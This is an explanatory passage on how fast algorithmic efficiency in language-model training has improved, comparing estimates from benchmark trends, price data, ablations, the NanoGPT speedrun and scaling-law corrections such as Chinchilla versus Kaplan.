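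They consider this approach less reliable than the main one because differences between companies can look like progress over time. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points implies that training becomes more efficient by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, each year. But the gap came from the two companies' different methods and budgets, not from a fivefold improvement in training methods during that month.

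### Scher's line through the cheapest models

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, thought direct observation deserved more weight because the main estimate gets its k from only 12 models, while the direct one uses more. His own version, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), covers models from 2023 to 2025. It takes training compute from Epoch AI's database and measures capability with the Intelligence Index, which the model-testing company Artificial Analysis calculates by averaging ten benchmarks.

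Scher picked a threshold on the index and went through the models in order of release, keeping each one that reached the threshold with less compute than any model before it. He then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. At a threshold of 30, for example, 31 models reached it, and five of them set successive records for low compute between December 2024 and September 2025. Along the line fitted to those five, compute falls by a factor of about 17 a year.

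He repeated this at twelve thresholds. The required compute fell by a median of 16× a year, halving about every three months. When he weighted each line by how much he trusted it, the average was 57× a year, which he rounds to 60×, or a halving every two months.

The lines show the compute needed falling by anywhere from 2× to 30,000× a year. The slowest line connects two models released five weeks apart. The fastest, at a threshold of 45, starts with xAI's Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later with far less compute.

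One critic objected that the whole result depended on two models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. Their developers, xAI and Meta, are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods by using a great deal of compute. A trend line for required compute that starts from such a model drops steeply when an efficient developer reaches the same score, even if that developer's methods haven't changed. On this view, catching up with Grok is different from catching up with GPT or Claude, so averaging the two gives a rate that is accurate for neither.

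When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×. He also noted that the lines at thresholds of 30, 35 and 40, which don't include either model, fall by 16× to 26× a year. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but thought the drop in the average was large for two data points.

The higher figure is also fragile, because it depends heavily on the line at a threshold of 45. That line stays above 3,000× a year whichever single model is removed, including Grok 3, but leaving out the whole line and keeping Scher's other weights lowers the average to about 25×. The median is the better summary because it doesn't depend on how extreme the steepest line is, though it too varies with the choice of data. It is 13× with only the models whose compute Epoch AI is confident about, and 70× with every model that has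 any compute estimate.

Scher and the critic disagreed less than it seemed. The critic predicted that the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall by a factor of about 13 over the following year, while Scher predicted a factor of 20. Scher's overall estimate, which also takes earlier studies into account, is a 20-fold reduction per year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

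### Catching up is easier than leading

Scher estimates catch-up progress, which is the fall in compute needed to match what an earlier model could do. Frontier progress is how much a leading developer gains from better methods. It is harder to measure because nobody has trained the comparison model, which would use the old method and enough extra compute to match the new model.

Suppose a company uses 10^26 FLOP to train the best model in the world. A year later, a rival matches it with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, partly by training on text that the first model generated, so catch-up progress that year was 20×. In the same year, the first company uses another 10^26 FLOP with improved methods and gets a model as good as the old methods would have produced with 3 × 10^26, so frontier progress was 3×. Both figures are correct, and they can differ this much even if both developers worked equally hard.

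The rival had several advantages that whoever goes first lacks. It could learn from the leader's outputs, knew that the goal was reachable, and may have read how the leader got there. The leader may also have wasted compute, as xAI apparently did with Grok 3, leaving the rival plenty of room for savings.

Frontier progress could still be the faster of the two if extra compute barely improves old methods near the record, as Erdil and Besiroglu described for image classifiers. Scher doubts that returns diminish this sharply on practical tasks, where the evidence is less clear than for loss.

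The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* is closer to a measure of frontier progress, because it follows the most capable models of each period and excludes models the team knew were distilled (trained on a larger model's outputs). When Ho and colleagues instead followed the most efficient models (those with the highest b), whatever their capability, the estimated rate rose from 6× to 9× a year. This fits the idea that catch-up is faster, but the second estimate has a range of 3× to 40×, so the difference could easily be noise.

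### The same compute, five years later

Comparing two models with equal training compute avoids having to fit a trend line through successive records. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Each took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 16,000 questions on academic and professional subjects.

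To convert the difference in scores into compute, we need to know how much compute a GPT-3-style model would need to reach the higher score. Ho used the relationship between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models, and concluded that efficiency had improved by 2× to 5× a year. Over a little more than five years, that compounds to between about 40× and 4,000×, so a GPT-3-style model would have needed somewhere between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP to match gpt-oss-20b.

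OpenAI's methods improved as its models grew, so the GPT trend overstates the effect of compute, and the comparison therefore underestimates the gain from better methods. Two other factors push the estimate up. gpt-oss-20b works through a question before it answers, which takes extra compute that the comparison ignores, and MMLU has been public since 2020, so later training data may contain some of its questions. The comparison is still useful as an order-of-magnitude check, because it makes a rate close to 1× hard to believe. It doesn't support 60×, but it covers a longer period than Scher's data, and most of that period came before reasoning models.

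### What falling prices measure

The price of using a model has fallen fast too. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark to get the cost of the whole test. Price per token alone would make reasoning models look cheaper than they are, because they may have a low price per token but use many tokens.

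Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on a mock mathematics competition. These estimates come from fitting the logarithm of price to score and date. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is 4.7-fold a year, but it is based on so few models that the uncertainty interval includes no fall.

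Thinner profit margins and cheaper chips account for part of this. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Because the companies that host these models compete, they can't charge much more than their costs. Prices for these models fell about 4.6× a year on both the science and the mathematics questions. Dividing by their estimate of hardware improvement leaves 3.2× a year for science (90% interval 1.5× to 6.8×) and 3.3× for mathematics (1.4× to 7.9×).

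The 3× figure applies to the models that offered the best value. Across all open-weight models, the adjusted cost fell only 1.9-fold a year on mathematics and rose slightly on the science questions. The rate again depends on the level of performance. Before any adjustment, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of science scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

Even after these corrections, the result measures the compute needed to run a model, while the other estimates measure the compute needed to train one. Developers can trade one for the other. Training a small model on extra text to reduce inference compute looks like progress in the price data but a step backwards in the training-compute data. Reasoning has the opposite effect, since a model trained with little compute can reach a high score by using many tokens on each answer. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability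 in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites a tradeoff in which 10 to 100 times more training compute reduces inference compute roughly tenfold.

The 3× from prices and the 3× from the 2024 study of published losses cover different periods and different kinds of compute, and either could have changed without the other, so the first doesn't confirm the second. Even as the price of a given score fell, the cost of running whichever model held the record score rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year.

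### Shared weaknesses

Most training-compute estimates for recent models come from Epoch AI, because companies seldom disclose their own figures. A missing estimate can make a trend line look steeper or shallower than it should. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level first, and may have used less compute, but it isn't in Scher's data because there is no reliable estimate of its compute. Including it could have made the line less steep.

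Errors in the compute figures have a more predictable effect on Scher's method, which always selects the model with the lowest compute. A figure that is too low can set a false record, while one that is too high usually has no effect. Most lines have between two and eight models, so one false record can change the estimated rate a lot. Scher's early versions gave rates of around 200× a year until he corrected a few mistaken entries.

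Post-training raises benchmark scores, but the compute figures mostly cover pretraining. Scher thinks post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of the models he studied, though not for Grok 4. If that ratio is growing, the figures overstate how much the compute needed for a given score has fallen.

Estimates based on training compute also leave out the compute used at inference. Scher checked his trend against two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Qwen3-30B-A3B beat it with 7.8 × 10^23, about 11 times less, which corresponds to a fall of about 47× a year. But the newer model produced around 60 million tokens when answering the index's questions, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Scher estimates that running the whole index cost about $38 with the newer model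 and $3.40 with the older one.

Distillation also hides compute, because the usual count leaves out the larger teacher model. In an early case that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, a saving of more than 30× if only the smaller model is counted. That saving is real for estimates of how soon other developers can match a leading model, provided the teacher is available to them.

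Developers may also train for the tests. Ho and colleagues compared capability scores based on benchmarks that leading companies report with scores based on benchmarks they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, a difference that random splits of the benchmarks could easily produce. This is somewhat reassuring, but at a k of 0.168, 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of two in compute, so even an effect too small for this test to detect could matter over a year or two.

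Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives another reason for caution. Progress sped up on three measures of capability around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning. It didn't speed up on a fourth, which is based on unusual programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because recent training hasn't focused on that kind of task. If so, some of the measured gain is specific to the kinds of work developers chose to train for.

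Most of these problems make progress look faster than it was, which is a reason to discount the 60× estimate more heavily than the 6× one. Correcting for them would not lower every estimate to 3×, however. The 2024 study measured loss only up to 2023, so it missed nearly all the benefit of post-training, and capability has grown faster since. Even if both methods worked perfectly, one would expect benchmarks of recent models to show a higher rate than that study found.

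Ho's best guess in the 2026 essay is about 10× a year, counting all training compute, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his estimate might change from one day to the next. The approaches that agree on several-fold progress are less independent than they seem, because the recent ones share compute figures and many benchmarks. But the comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b and the price data have different weaknesses and still show several-fold gains.

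Tadepalli estimates a lower rate, about 2.5× a year, by giving half the weight to the price-based estimate and splitting the rest among three older or narrower ones. That weighting suits a paper about how much work a fixed stock of chips can do. The combined figure leaves out Scher's estimate and those from *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, so it isn't evidence against them.

The intervals below aren't directly comparable because some describe statistical error within one method, some the spread between groups of models, and some a researcher's personal uncertainty.

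| Estimate | Period | Method | Rate per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study of 231 models | 2012–2023 | One formula fitted to published losses | about 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, main model | 2023–2025 | Capability scores, with k from three Llama families | 6× | 1× to 50× (95% intervals across families) |
| Ho and colleagues, least squares | 2023–2025 | Capability fitted to compute and date together | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
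| Ho and colleagues, direct observation | 2023–2025 | Lines through models of similar capability | 10× | 2× to 400× (across bands) |
| Scher, published by MIRI | 2023–2025 | Lines through successive low-compute records | 16× (median) to 60× (weighted) | 2× to 200× (80%, around an overall judgement of 20×) |
| GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, from Epoch AI | 2020–2025 | MMLU scores at equal training compute | 2× to 5× | none given |
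| Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Price of running open-weight models, adjusted for hardware | about 3× | 1.4× to 7.9× (90%, two benchmarks) |
| Tadepalli | 2012–2025 | Weighted pool of four estimates | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |
| Anson Ho, for Epoch AI | as of 2026 | Personal judgement, all training compute | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

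## How much do the small refinements add up to?

Benchmark scores and published losses measure the combined effect of every change in how developers train models. To isolate the effect of one change, researchers run an ablation. They train a model with and without a component and compare how much compute each version needs to reach the same loss. The ratio is the component's compute-equivalent gain.

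### One component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, using 20 tokens of web text per parameter. Each run took only about 10^15 FLOP. They retuned the learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the parameters) for each version and compared the versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached.

| Component | What it does | Change | Gain |
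|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Sets how strongly each unit responds to its input | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Position encoding | Marks each token's place in the text | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44× |
| Normalisation, placement | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | After each block of calculations to before it | 1.87× |
| Normalisation, type | As above, with a simpler calculation | LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09× |
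| Learning-rate schedule | Changes the size of the adjustments as training goes on | Three common schedules | under 1.05× |
| Optimizer | Turns prediction errors into adjustments to the parameters | SGD to AdamW | 1.67× |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only a few of many sub-networks for each token | Not tested; taken from earlier publications | up to 2× |

None of the tested changes doubles efficiency, and their gains vary widely. Moving the normalisation improves efficiency by about as much as the gains from the better activation function, rotary encoding, RMSNorm and the newer schedule multiplied together.

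Estimates also vary between studies. Gundlach and colleagues put the benefit of rotary encoding at 44%, but cite an earlier estimate of 10% to 30%. They expect the benefit to depend on text length, and their passages were only 128 tokens long.

The disagreement over mixture of experts is much wider. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) put its gain at 7× to 11×. The upper figure is the number of chip hours Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B divided by the number DeepSeek used for V3, and Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that the two models differ in many other ways. The 7× comes from a cleaner comparison at equal operations per token, but is still several times the limit that Gundlach and colleagues took from other experiments.

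### Why the gains don't multiply

Gundlach and colleagues also undid the changes to the activation function, position encoding, normalisation and schedule all at once, which produced something close to the 2017 Transformer. The gains measured separately multiply to 3.55×, but the modern version was only 1.33× as efficient as the old one. For the whole step from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the corresponding figures are the 21.7× and 7.9× mentioned earlier.

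They explain this with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine might run far worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the parts around it don't fit. Comparing it with a modern engine in the modern car would therefore overrate the modern engine. The components of a training recipe depend on each other similarly. For example, the optimizer Adam helps Transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers.

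Suppose, as a made-up example, that an old recipe needs 100 units of compute. Either of two changes alone reduces that to 90, and both together reduce it to 50, so their combined gain is 2×. Removing either change from the finished recipe raises the compute from 50 to 90, which suggests a gain of 1.8× per change, and multiplying the two gives 3.2×. Adding either change to the old recipe suggests a gain of only 1.1× per change, and multiplying those gives 1.2×. If the two changes solve the same problem, additions overstate the total instead, and removals understate it.

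However, some of the gap between 3.55× and 1.33× may be due to how the gains were measured. The separate gains come from runs at one model size. The 1.33× and the 7.9× come from curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to runs of 10^16 FLOP or more, then extrapolated to a loss that a Transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP. In a footnote, they also give results from individual training runs, which are 2.7× from the old Transformer to the new and 5.9× from the LSTM to the new. Compared with that 2.7×, the 3.55× from multiplying the separate gains is only a moderate overstatement.

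The choice also changes the share of the gain credited to refinements since 2017. On a log scale, they account for about 14% of the gain from the LSTM to the modern Transformer with the fitted curves, and 56% with the individual runs. The experiment is good evidence that the total gain is modest in very small models, but it doesn't clearly show how much of that gain came from the new design and how much from later refinements.

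Including rough figures from the literature for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers brings the total to about 76×. That is far below the 2024 study's 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to innovations that help more at larger scale.

### How much depends on tuning

An ablation is fair only if the researchers tune both versions equally well. In one check, Gundlach and colleagues trained a small LSTM with and without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it doesn't memorise a small dataset. LSTM researchers used to rely on dropout, but the model reached a loss of 6.5 with the recommended dropout settings and 5.9 without dropout. On the curve the team fitted for LSTMs, that difference corresponds to roughly eight times the compute, about as much as the modern Transformer's whole measured advantage.

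The comparison between Transformers and LSTMs was run without dropout, so dropout doesn't skew it. But researchers have spent years working out how to tune Transformers and have published little on tuning LSTMs at scale, so a better-tuned LSTM could narrow the gap. Something similar happened with optimizers. Researchers long thought SGD was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until later work found settings that nearly closed the gap.

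### Two sizes of GPT-2

Sanderson and colleagues added components to an older model design instead of removing them from a newer one. They trained GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps, and counted how many steps each modified version took to reach the unmodified model's final loss.

| Addition | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
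| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The combined gain here is close to the product of the individual gains, which is 3.65× for the smaller model and 1.92× for the larger. FlashAttention performs the same calculation in a different order, so its 1.06× is probably noise and gives an idea of how precise the other numbers are.

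Sanderson and colleagues call such advances compute-independent, meaning they help at any scale, and credit them with a large part of the progress in language models. They conclude that models would keep improving even if nobody could get more computing power, so restrictions on chip exports can slow progress but not stop it.

The experiment shows that useful refinements work on a small budget. It is weaker evidence that their value stays the same at larger scale, because the combined gain fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size. All the runs also stopped far short of the about 600,000 steps that full training takes, so the results may partly favor recipes that learn quickly at the start.

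Sanderson and colleagues also attribute only a small share of the gains to these refinements in their estimates from the literature. They put the gain from the Transformer at 20× to 50×, from mixture of experts at 7× to 11×, and from sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones, at 4.8× to 7×. They class all three as compute-dependent. Layer normalisation and rotary encoding are worth about 1.7× each. If the gains multiply, these two together make up less than 15% of the total on a log scale.

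They also tested sparse attention themselves and report gains of 0.52× in the smaller model and 0.96× in the larger, which fits their expectation that it needs scale. But the larger model with sparse attention ended with a loss of 3.418, lower than the plain model's 3.542, so by their definition its gain should be above 1×. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the larger model's result shouldn't count for much.

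### Eighty-one improvements to one recipe

Ablations cover a short list of components that researchers already consider important. The best evidence for what a long series of small changes can do comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition. Contestants race to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. According to the project's description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, they can change almost anything except the stream of training and test text, but must repeat their runs enough times to rule out a lucky result.

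Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, provided the starting point by reproducing the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. Training took 45 minutes in May 2024. By April 2026, the list had grown to 82 records and training was 33 times as fast, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. At that speed, training takes a little over 80 seconds. The 81 improvements after the first record average about 4% each.

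The individual gains were larger at the beginning. On a log scale, five of the first dozen records account for nearly half of the total speedup, though three of those five combined several changes. The largest, in October 2024, cut the time from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes with four changes at once. After the 19th record, in January 2025, no single contribution improved the time by more than 8%, but together they cut the remaining time by 57% in 15 months. That is a 2.3× speedup, or about 2× a year.

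*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists a typical batch of 16 changes from 2025, each of which saved between half a second and four seconds. Ten changes to the model or its training saved about 19 seconds in total, and six engineering changes saved about nine.

In an earlier note, METR (2026) used an AI model to help sort the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, while adaptations of existing work and ideas from the speedrun itself contributed further factors of 3.0 and 1.6. The first 20 records mostly applied what other researchers had worked out since GPT-2, so the 33× speedup reflects more than two years of progress.

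METR's estimates of effort support the same conclusion. Before the 19th record, a 1% speedup cost around $200 of contributors' time, and afterwards about $2,500, or 16 hours' work. The later cost stayed roughly constant while the training time halved, so at least over that range the small improvements were not getting harder to find. These estimates are rough because they rely on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's guesses about the rest, and they leave out the work behind any borrowed idea.

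### Fewer operations or faster code?

The speedrun measures time, so contestants can win by getting the chips to work faster or by using fewer operations. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach (2026) used AI models to help estimate how many operations (FLOP) each record took. He found that nearly all of the speedup came from fewer operations, while everything else contributed only about 1.1×. By early 2025 the recipe needed 0.73 billion training tokens instead of 10 billion, which accounts for most of the improvement by then.

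The 1.1× must be a net figure. Two successive records in October 2024 reduced the time from 15.2 to 12.0 minutes, a speedup of about 1.27×, by spreading part of the work across the chips and upgrading a software library. If the estimate is right, other changes made the code slower per operation and offset part of that gain.

The number of operations needed fell by about 1.6× a year, counting from GPT-2's release in 2019. This excludes gains from better data, since the speedrun doesn't allow changes to the text. The rate is close to the 1.58× a year that Gundlach gets by interpolating his team's experiments to models of about 10^18 FLOP, but he is suspicious of the match because the two estimates disagree over the years they share. For 2019 to 2023, the experiments predict a total gain of 2.85×, while the speedrun's rate implies 6.8×. The experiments may have missed useful innovations, or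 the speedrun may include tricks that work only for one small model and one target.

Probably only some of the speedrun's methods carry over to larger models. Keller Jordan, who started the competition, agrees that some are unlikely to work at scale, such as limiting how extreme the model's raw output scores can get. But the competition also produced Muon, an optimizer that developers later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. On a second track, with a 350-million-parameter model, most of the improvement came in a single step, when contestants applied what they had learned on the smaller model.

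In October 2024, the speedrun recipe was also used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which matched the largest GPT-2 model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage. Training cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's earlier recipe, a 2.5-fold saving. At that point, the speedrun trained the small model about 3.5 times as fast as it had at the start, so most of the gain from these early changes carried over to a model twelve times as large. Nobody has published a comparable test of the later changes at the scale of a leading model.

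### From $43,000 to $73

Karpathy's figures for the largest GPT-2 model are the best-known summary of this kind of progress. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI trained the model in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. In January 2026, Karpathy spent about $73 to train a model that beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 benchmarks, using one machine with eight H100s for about three hours. The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5× a year. Many of the latest savings came from the speedrun.

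Cheaper chips explain a good part of this. Gundlach estimates that a dollar bought about ten times as many operations in 2024 as in 2019, based on the chips' maximum speeds and rental prices.

Comparing operation counts isolates the algorithmic part more directly. Documentation for Karpathy's training code, hosted by Mintlify, lists 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP for a three-hour run that beats GPT-2's score. OpenAI never published the total for GPT-2, but Karpathy believes the model trained on about 100 billion tokens. With 1.5 billion parameters, the 6ND rule gives 9 × 10^20 FLOP. The operations needed therefore fell about 21-fold, and the other factor of 28 came from cheaper chips and faster code, including 8-bit arithmetic.

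A 21-fold gain over seven years is only about 1.5× a year. Gundlach thinks the GPT-2 estimate could be wrong by a factor of three either way, which would put the rate between 1.3× and 1.8×. Not all of this gain came from small refinements, because the new run also used better text and a better balance between model size and data. The total is still smaller than the speedrun's gain on fixed data. Errors in the GPT-2 estimate could explain this, but so could some speedrun tricks failing to transfer.

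The contribution of faster code is less certain. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training to GPT-2's level became 707 times as fast on fixed hardware between 2019 and 2026. Whitfill and Gundlach both put the gain in FLOP efficiency at 1.6× to 1.7× a year, or very roughly 30× over the period. That would leave a factor of about 20 for lower-precision arithmetic, FlashAttention and other ways to get more from each chip, which is several times what Gundlach finds.

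### Refinements that save few operations

In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, FlashAttention had almost no effect on the number of steps, but it cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger. Gundlach argues that the main value of such engineering is to make very large models practical, which a comparison at GPT-2's scale can't show.

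Other refinements, such as RMSNorm and newer learning-rate schedules, save few operations, but Gundlach and colleagues note that they make training more stable and reliable. Tests on a model with 3.6 million parameters are unlikely to show much of this benefit.

The optimizer comparison has the same limitation. The 1.67× gain from AdamW comes from runs that processed text in batches of 64 passages. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to train a scaled-up Transformer using SGD with batches of more than 128 passages. Large runs use far bigger batches to keep thousands of chips busy. At that size, AdamW may be what allows the run to finish, and compute multipliers measured on small models don't include that benefit.

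## Why do some innovations gain more at larger scale?

The small-scale tests and the 2024 study's 22,000× estimate could both be roughly right if some innovations save a larger fraction of the compute in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues argue that two innovations do this and account for most of the progress up to 2023: the Transformer, and the better balance between model size and training data that Hoffmann and colleagues found.

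### How a steeper curve changes the gain

Reducible loss is the part of the loss above the floor, which more compute can remove. Suppose it falls as A·C^(−a) under an old method and as B·C^(−b) under a new one, where C is training compute and the other letters are constants. If the old method uses compute C, the new one reaches the same loss with a different amount, C′, for which

B·C′^(−b) = A·C^(−a)

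Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C/C′ = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute as long as both curves keep their shape.

For example, suppose an old method has a reducible loss of 1 at 10^18 FLOP and an exponent of 0.05. A steeper new method has the same loss at 10^18 FLOP but an exponent of 0.10. The factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss grows as C^0.5, where C is the old method's compute. A parallel new method keeps the exponent of 0.05 and needs a third of the old method's compute at every scale.

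| Compute, old method | Reducible loss | Steeper method needs | Gain | Parallel method needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.00 | 10^18 | 1× | 3.3 × 10^17 | 3× |
| 10^20 | 0.79 | 10^19 | 10× | 3.3 × 10^19 | 3× |
| 10^22 | 0.63 | 10^20 | 100× | 3.3 × 10^21 | 3× |
| 10^24 | 0.50 | 10^21 | 1,000× | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3× |

A laboratory that compared the methods only at 10^18 FLOP would choose the parallel one and see no use for the steeper one. By 10^20 FLOP, the steeper one is already better.

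The size of a growing gain also depends on which method's compute is held fixed. A developer using the steeper method needs only 10^20 FLOP to match what the old method achieves with 10^22, a gain of 100×. But if the developer spends 10^22 FLOP on the steeper method, the old method would need 10^26 to match it, a gain of 10,000×. The gain grows as C^(b/a − 1) when C is the new method's compute, which is faster than when C is the old method's compute.

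### LSTMs against Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues measured the exponents of three designs: an LSTM, a "retro" Transformer close to the 2017 original, and a modern Transformer. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs covered a similar range. All trained on the same web text, in passages of 128 tokens, with 40 training tokens per parameter.

Gundlach and colleagues tuned each design separately. In short trial runs, they tested eight learning rates at each of 11 model widths, estimated the best rate for each width, and used the trend to set the rate for the full runs. Most of the other LSTM settings came from Melis and colleagues (2017), who had tuned LSTMs shortly before Transformers replaced them. Gundlach's team then subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the losses and fitted a power law to the best results from 10^16 FLOP upwards.

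The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The modern Transformer's steeper slope increased its advantage over the LSTM from 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 to 29× at a loss of 4.4. Extending the curves to roughly 2 × 10^18 FLOP, the compute of notable models in 2017, gives an advantage of about 77×.

Even the 29× seems to involve some extrapolation. On the fitted curve, an LSTM needs around 10^18 FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4, but the largest LSTM in the experiment was trained with only about 10^17 FLOP, by the 6ND rule.

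The two Transformers have nearly the same slope, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the refinements since 2017 as scale-invariant. They also found little difference in slope between the optimizers SGD and AdamW. But even a small difference in slope can matter over a long extrapolation. If the exponents are 0.089 and 0.093, the refinements' gain would grow by a factor of about 1.9 between 10^16 FLOP and the compute of 2023, which is more than the 1.33× gain the team measured for them at small scale.

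### Why would one design have a steeper slope?

Many researchers thought that a better design shifts the loss curve without changing its slope, and theorists have mostly attributed the slope to the training data. Earlier experiments cited by Gundlach and colleagues produced conflicting results. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs on speech, but Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference in slope between several designs, including a Transformer-LSTM hybrid.

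One likely cause is that an LSTM compresses what it has read into a memory of fixed size, however long the passage gets. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers on passages of 1,024 tokens and compared their losses at each position. The LSTMs predicted the early tokens as well as Transformers of the same size, but fell behind on later ones. Larger Transformers also improved faster as they saw more of a passage. If this is the main cause, the difference in slope measured in the newer experiment may be too small, because its passages were only 128 tokens long.

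Depth is another possible explanation. The Transformers in the experiment gained layers as they became wider, while every LSTM in the main comparison had a single layer. Gundlach and colleagues used one layer because LSTMs with two layers did worse at every size they tried. As a result, extra compute could only be used to make the LSTM wider or train it for longer.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, also connect slope with depth. They changed the Transformer's scaling exponent by altering its design, and they attribute the change to how much usable depth a network gets for a given compute budget. The largest changes came from model growth, in which the network becomes deeper during training. A 7.4-billion-parameter model of this kind used about 20 times less compute than the 13-billion-parameter version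 of GPT-3 and matched it on a set of benchmarks. Some of that saving may come from better data, since GPT-3 dates from 2020. The change in exponent is more relevant here, because it means that design changes other than the Transformer can also make the curve steeper.

### Kaplan's mistake about data

The other large gain that depends on scale came from correcting a rule for how to allocate compute between model size and training data. For every tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended 5.5 times as many parameters and only 1.8 times as many training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2. After a thousandfold increase in compute, a developer following the older rule would use about a fifth as much text as one following the newer rule, and after a millionfold increase, about a twenty-fourth as much.

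The older rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Developers built larger models, up to the 530 billion parameters of Megatron-Turing NLG, but kept training them on about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, while Ho and colleagues note that GPT-3 and Google's PaLM used only 1.7 and 1.4.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule had misled Kaplan and colleagues, who used one long schedule for every run. A model evaluated partway through had not yet benefited from the smaller adjustments at the end. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation and several others with over 900 training runs. It reproduced the older result, then corrected one feature of the set-up at a time. The table shows the exponent that relates the best model size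 to compute. An exponent of 0.5 means that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion.

| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the older set-up | 0.86 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.70 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size | 0.52 |

These values are for one collection of web text. On another, the last value was 0.50. The learning rate schedule made little difference, and the final set-up didn't reduce the learning rate.

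The learning-rate warmup contributed to the mistake. Training usually starts with a low learning rate that rises over the first steps. Kaplan and colleagues spread this rise over about 1.6 billion tokens, which was too long for their small models. Those models had to train on more text than they should have needed just to finish the warmup. Because this inflated the small models' data requirements, the amount of text a model needs appeared to grow only slowly with compute.

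*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the discrepancy between the two laws to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out the embeddings, the table that converts each token into numbers. This hardly matters in a large model, but in a model with ten million other parameters, the embeddings are about half of the total. Pearce and Song trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. The published values were 0.50 for Chinchilla and 0.73 for Kaplan.

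Both explanations trace the error to conclusions from small models that don't hold for large ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how sensitive the original analysis was to various changes and confirmed the corrected rule.

### Why the mistake became more expensive

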